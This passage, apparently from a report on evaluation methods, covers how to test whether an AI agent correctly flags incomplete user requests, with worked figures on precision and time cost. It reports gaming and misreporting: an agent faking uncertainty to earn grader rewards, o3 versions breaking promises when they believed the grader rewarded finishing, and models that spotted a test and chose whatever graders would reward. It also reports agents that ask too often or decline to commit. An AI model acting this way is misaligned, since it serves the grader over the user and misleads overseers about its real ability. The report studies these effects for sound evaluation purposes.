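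As in other tests with removed items, each pair needs a check that the agent fails on the shortened version and succeeds once it has the missing detail. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) also applies this check.

Users have to supply the labels because the same request can be complete for one person and incomplete for another. "Move my Friday meetings to next week" is complete for a user whose Friday meetings can all move. Users should also say what is missing, so that the evaluator can check whether the agent flagged the right thing. Wen and colleagues used a prompt to classify responses by whether the agent recognised that something was missing, but not by whether it named the right item, so an agent could pass by flagging the wrong item.

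The evaluator should also separately record any flag that the agent could have resolved by exploring. Pu and colleagues count it as an error when an agent asks about something it could have discovered that way. If Maya's agent flags her time zone as unknown when her flights are in the calendar, the agent is right that it doesn't know, but it should check the calendar instead of asking her.

If the second model predicts the agent's misunderstandings as well as the agent does, the evaluator has no evidence that the agent has special knowledge of itself. The flags can still be useful, and the evaluator can use whichever model costs less to run. If both models fail to flag the same misunderstood requests, adding the second model will catch few additional misunderstandings.

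The final step matters because an agent can notice a gap and still be unable to use the answer. In the finance test, GPT-4o asked a question in 99% of cases, but its accuracy fell from 12.1% when it could only search to 4.6% when it could also ask. In 87% of its errors, it was still asking for details or declining to commit after the simulated user had replied. When it was given the intended interpretation directly, its accuracy rose to 93.1%. The simulated user could say only "yes", "no" or "I don't know", so GPT-4o might do better in ordinary conversation.

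The evaluator should supply only what the agent asked for. Huang and colleagues estimate how much an agent would gain by asking, but they note that they assume an answer restores all the missing information. Their estimate therefore credits a vague question with information it might not have obtained.

As a control, the evaluator can also answer the flagged question in one copy of the task and supply an irrelevant fact in another. If the draft improves equally in both, the extra message may simply have made the agent recheck its work. The answers should arrive before the agent commits to a plan, since Gulati and colleagues found that late answers lose much of their value.

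### What a flag is worth

Suppose the agent flags 70 of 100 incomplete requests and 20 of 100 complete ones, while a rule that flags short requests catches 65 of the incomplete ones and wrongly flags 25 of the complete ones. The agent's precision is 70/90, or 78%, and the rule's is 65/90, or 72%.

The agent classifies 150 of the 200 requests correctly, and the rule classifies 140 correctly. If they disagree on 50 requests and the agent is right on 30 of those, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 20% of the time. The test therefore gives little reason to think the agent does more than respond to length.

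Precision also depends on how common incomplete requests are. Matsnev made half of the test tasks incomplete, as in this example, but suppose that only one real request in ten is. Among 1,000 real requests, the agent would correctly flag 70 of the 100 incomplete ones and wrongly flag 180 of the 900 complete ones:

precision = 70 / (70 + 180) = 28%

Most of the agent's flags are now false alarms, even though the agent hasn't changed. If three in ten requests were incomplete, precision would be 60%. The evaluator therefore needs to estimate the real share of incomplete requests, and can do so by having users label a random sample of ordinary requests.

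The false-alarm rate also needs a larger test. With 20 flags on 100 complete requests, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 13% to 29%. If one request in ten is incomplete, precision could be anywhere from 21% to 37%, even if the 70% catch rate is exact.

Low precision doesn't make the flags worthless, because a question may take much less time than a mistake. Suppose each flag leads to a question that takes Maya 2 minutes and fully resolves any gap. For 1,000 requests, the total time she spends or loses would be:

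| Policy | Questions | Missed gaps | Minutes if a missed gap wastes 15 | Minutes if it wastes 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's flags | 250 | 30 | 950 | 2,000 |
| Short requests flagged | 290 | 35 | 1,105 | 2,330 |
| Never ask | 0 | 100 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Always ask | 1,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Having the agent ask only when it flags a gap beats both asking every time and never asking only if a missed gap wastes between about 7 and 50 minutes. It is the best policy at 15 minutes, for example. A mistake about the client call wastes 50 minutes, so relying on the flags there is no better than asking every time. A mistake about the budget review wastes 900 minutes, so Maya should have the agent ask every time.

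Accuracy would be misleading here. An agent that never flags anything is right on 90% of these requests, while the agent in the example is right on only 79%. But the agent that never flags loses Maya more time in both columns.

### Training on the measure

These tests become less reliable once developers train an agent on them, because the simplest way for the agent to improve its score is to look unsure. If every flag on an incomplete request earns a reward, the agent can add "some details may be unclear" to everything it writes. Developers can make this harder by including complete requests in the training and requiring the agent to name the missing item.

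Even rewarding the right question can teach an agent to ask too often. Wang and colleagues trained a small model on examples that asked about a particular kind of ambiguity. The trained model asked every time on two types of question. Its accuracy rose from 15% to 60% on questions about how a company defines a figure, but fell from 32.5% to 22.5% on questions about which part of a company the user meant. Before training, it had often answered the second type correctly without asking.

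Adding just 7 examples of not asking, in a set of 164, led the model to answer immediately without searching, and accuracy fell to 7.5% on one kind of question and 2.5% on the other. Letting the untrained model decide whether to ask, and using the trained model only when the untrained one chose to, brought accuracy to 30% and 35%. Each test had only 40 questions, but the results suggest that what to ask and when to ask should be trained and scored separately.

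A more capable agent could learn what its grader counts as a gap, rather than what matters to the user. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models behave this way. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. If the copies then differ in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the model is following the grader.

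The method was tested on versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late version broke an explicit promise in order to finish its task 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In this test, more training made the model more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded.

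An evaluator with access to training could adapt this to self-assessments. One copy of the agent would learn that graders reward flags while users prefer fewer questions, and the other would learn the reverse. If the first copy flags far more of the same requests than the second, its flags depend on the grader as well as on the requests. The test isn't foolproof. Højmark and colleagues also found that some models recognised such a conflict as a test, and one chose the user's preference because it predicted that graders would reward that choice.

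Some evidence also suggests that training can produce a more general skill. In HiL-Bench, training a model on database queries improved the questions it asked on software tasks, and vice versa. Wang and colleagues found that their trained model applied what it had learned to unseen questions about company segments and definitions of figures, but not to the rare questions about when to count revenue.

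This makes it unlikely that the models had only memorised particular questions. It doesn't rule out that they learned to please the grader, because both HiL-Bench domains use the same kind of judge, the same tool for asking, and only tasks with something missing, so a habit of asking what that judge rewards would also transfer. To distinguish this habit from an ability to notice gaps, the evaluator needs a new domain where users judge the flags and many of the requests are complete. An agent that has learned to please the old judge would have no particular advantage there, while one that has learned to notice gaps should still flag the incomplete requests and leave most of the complete ones alone.
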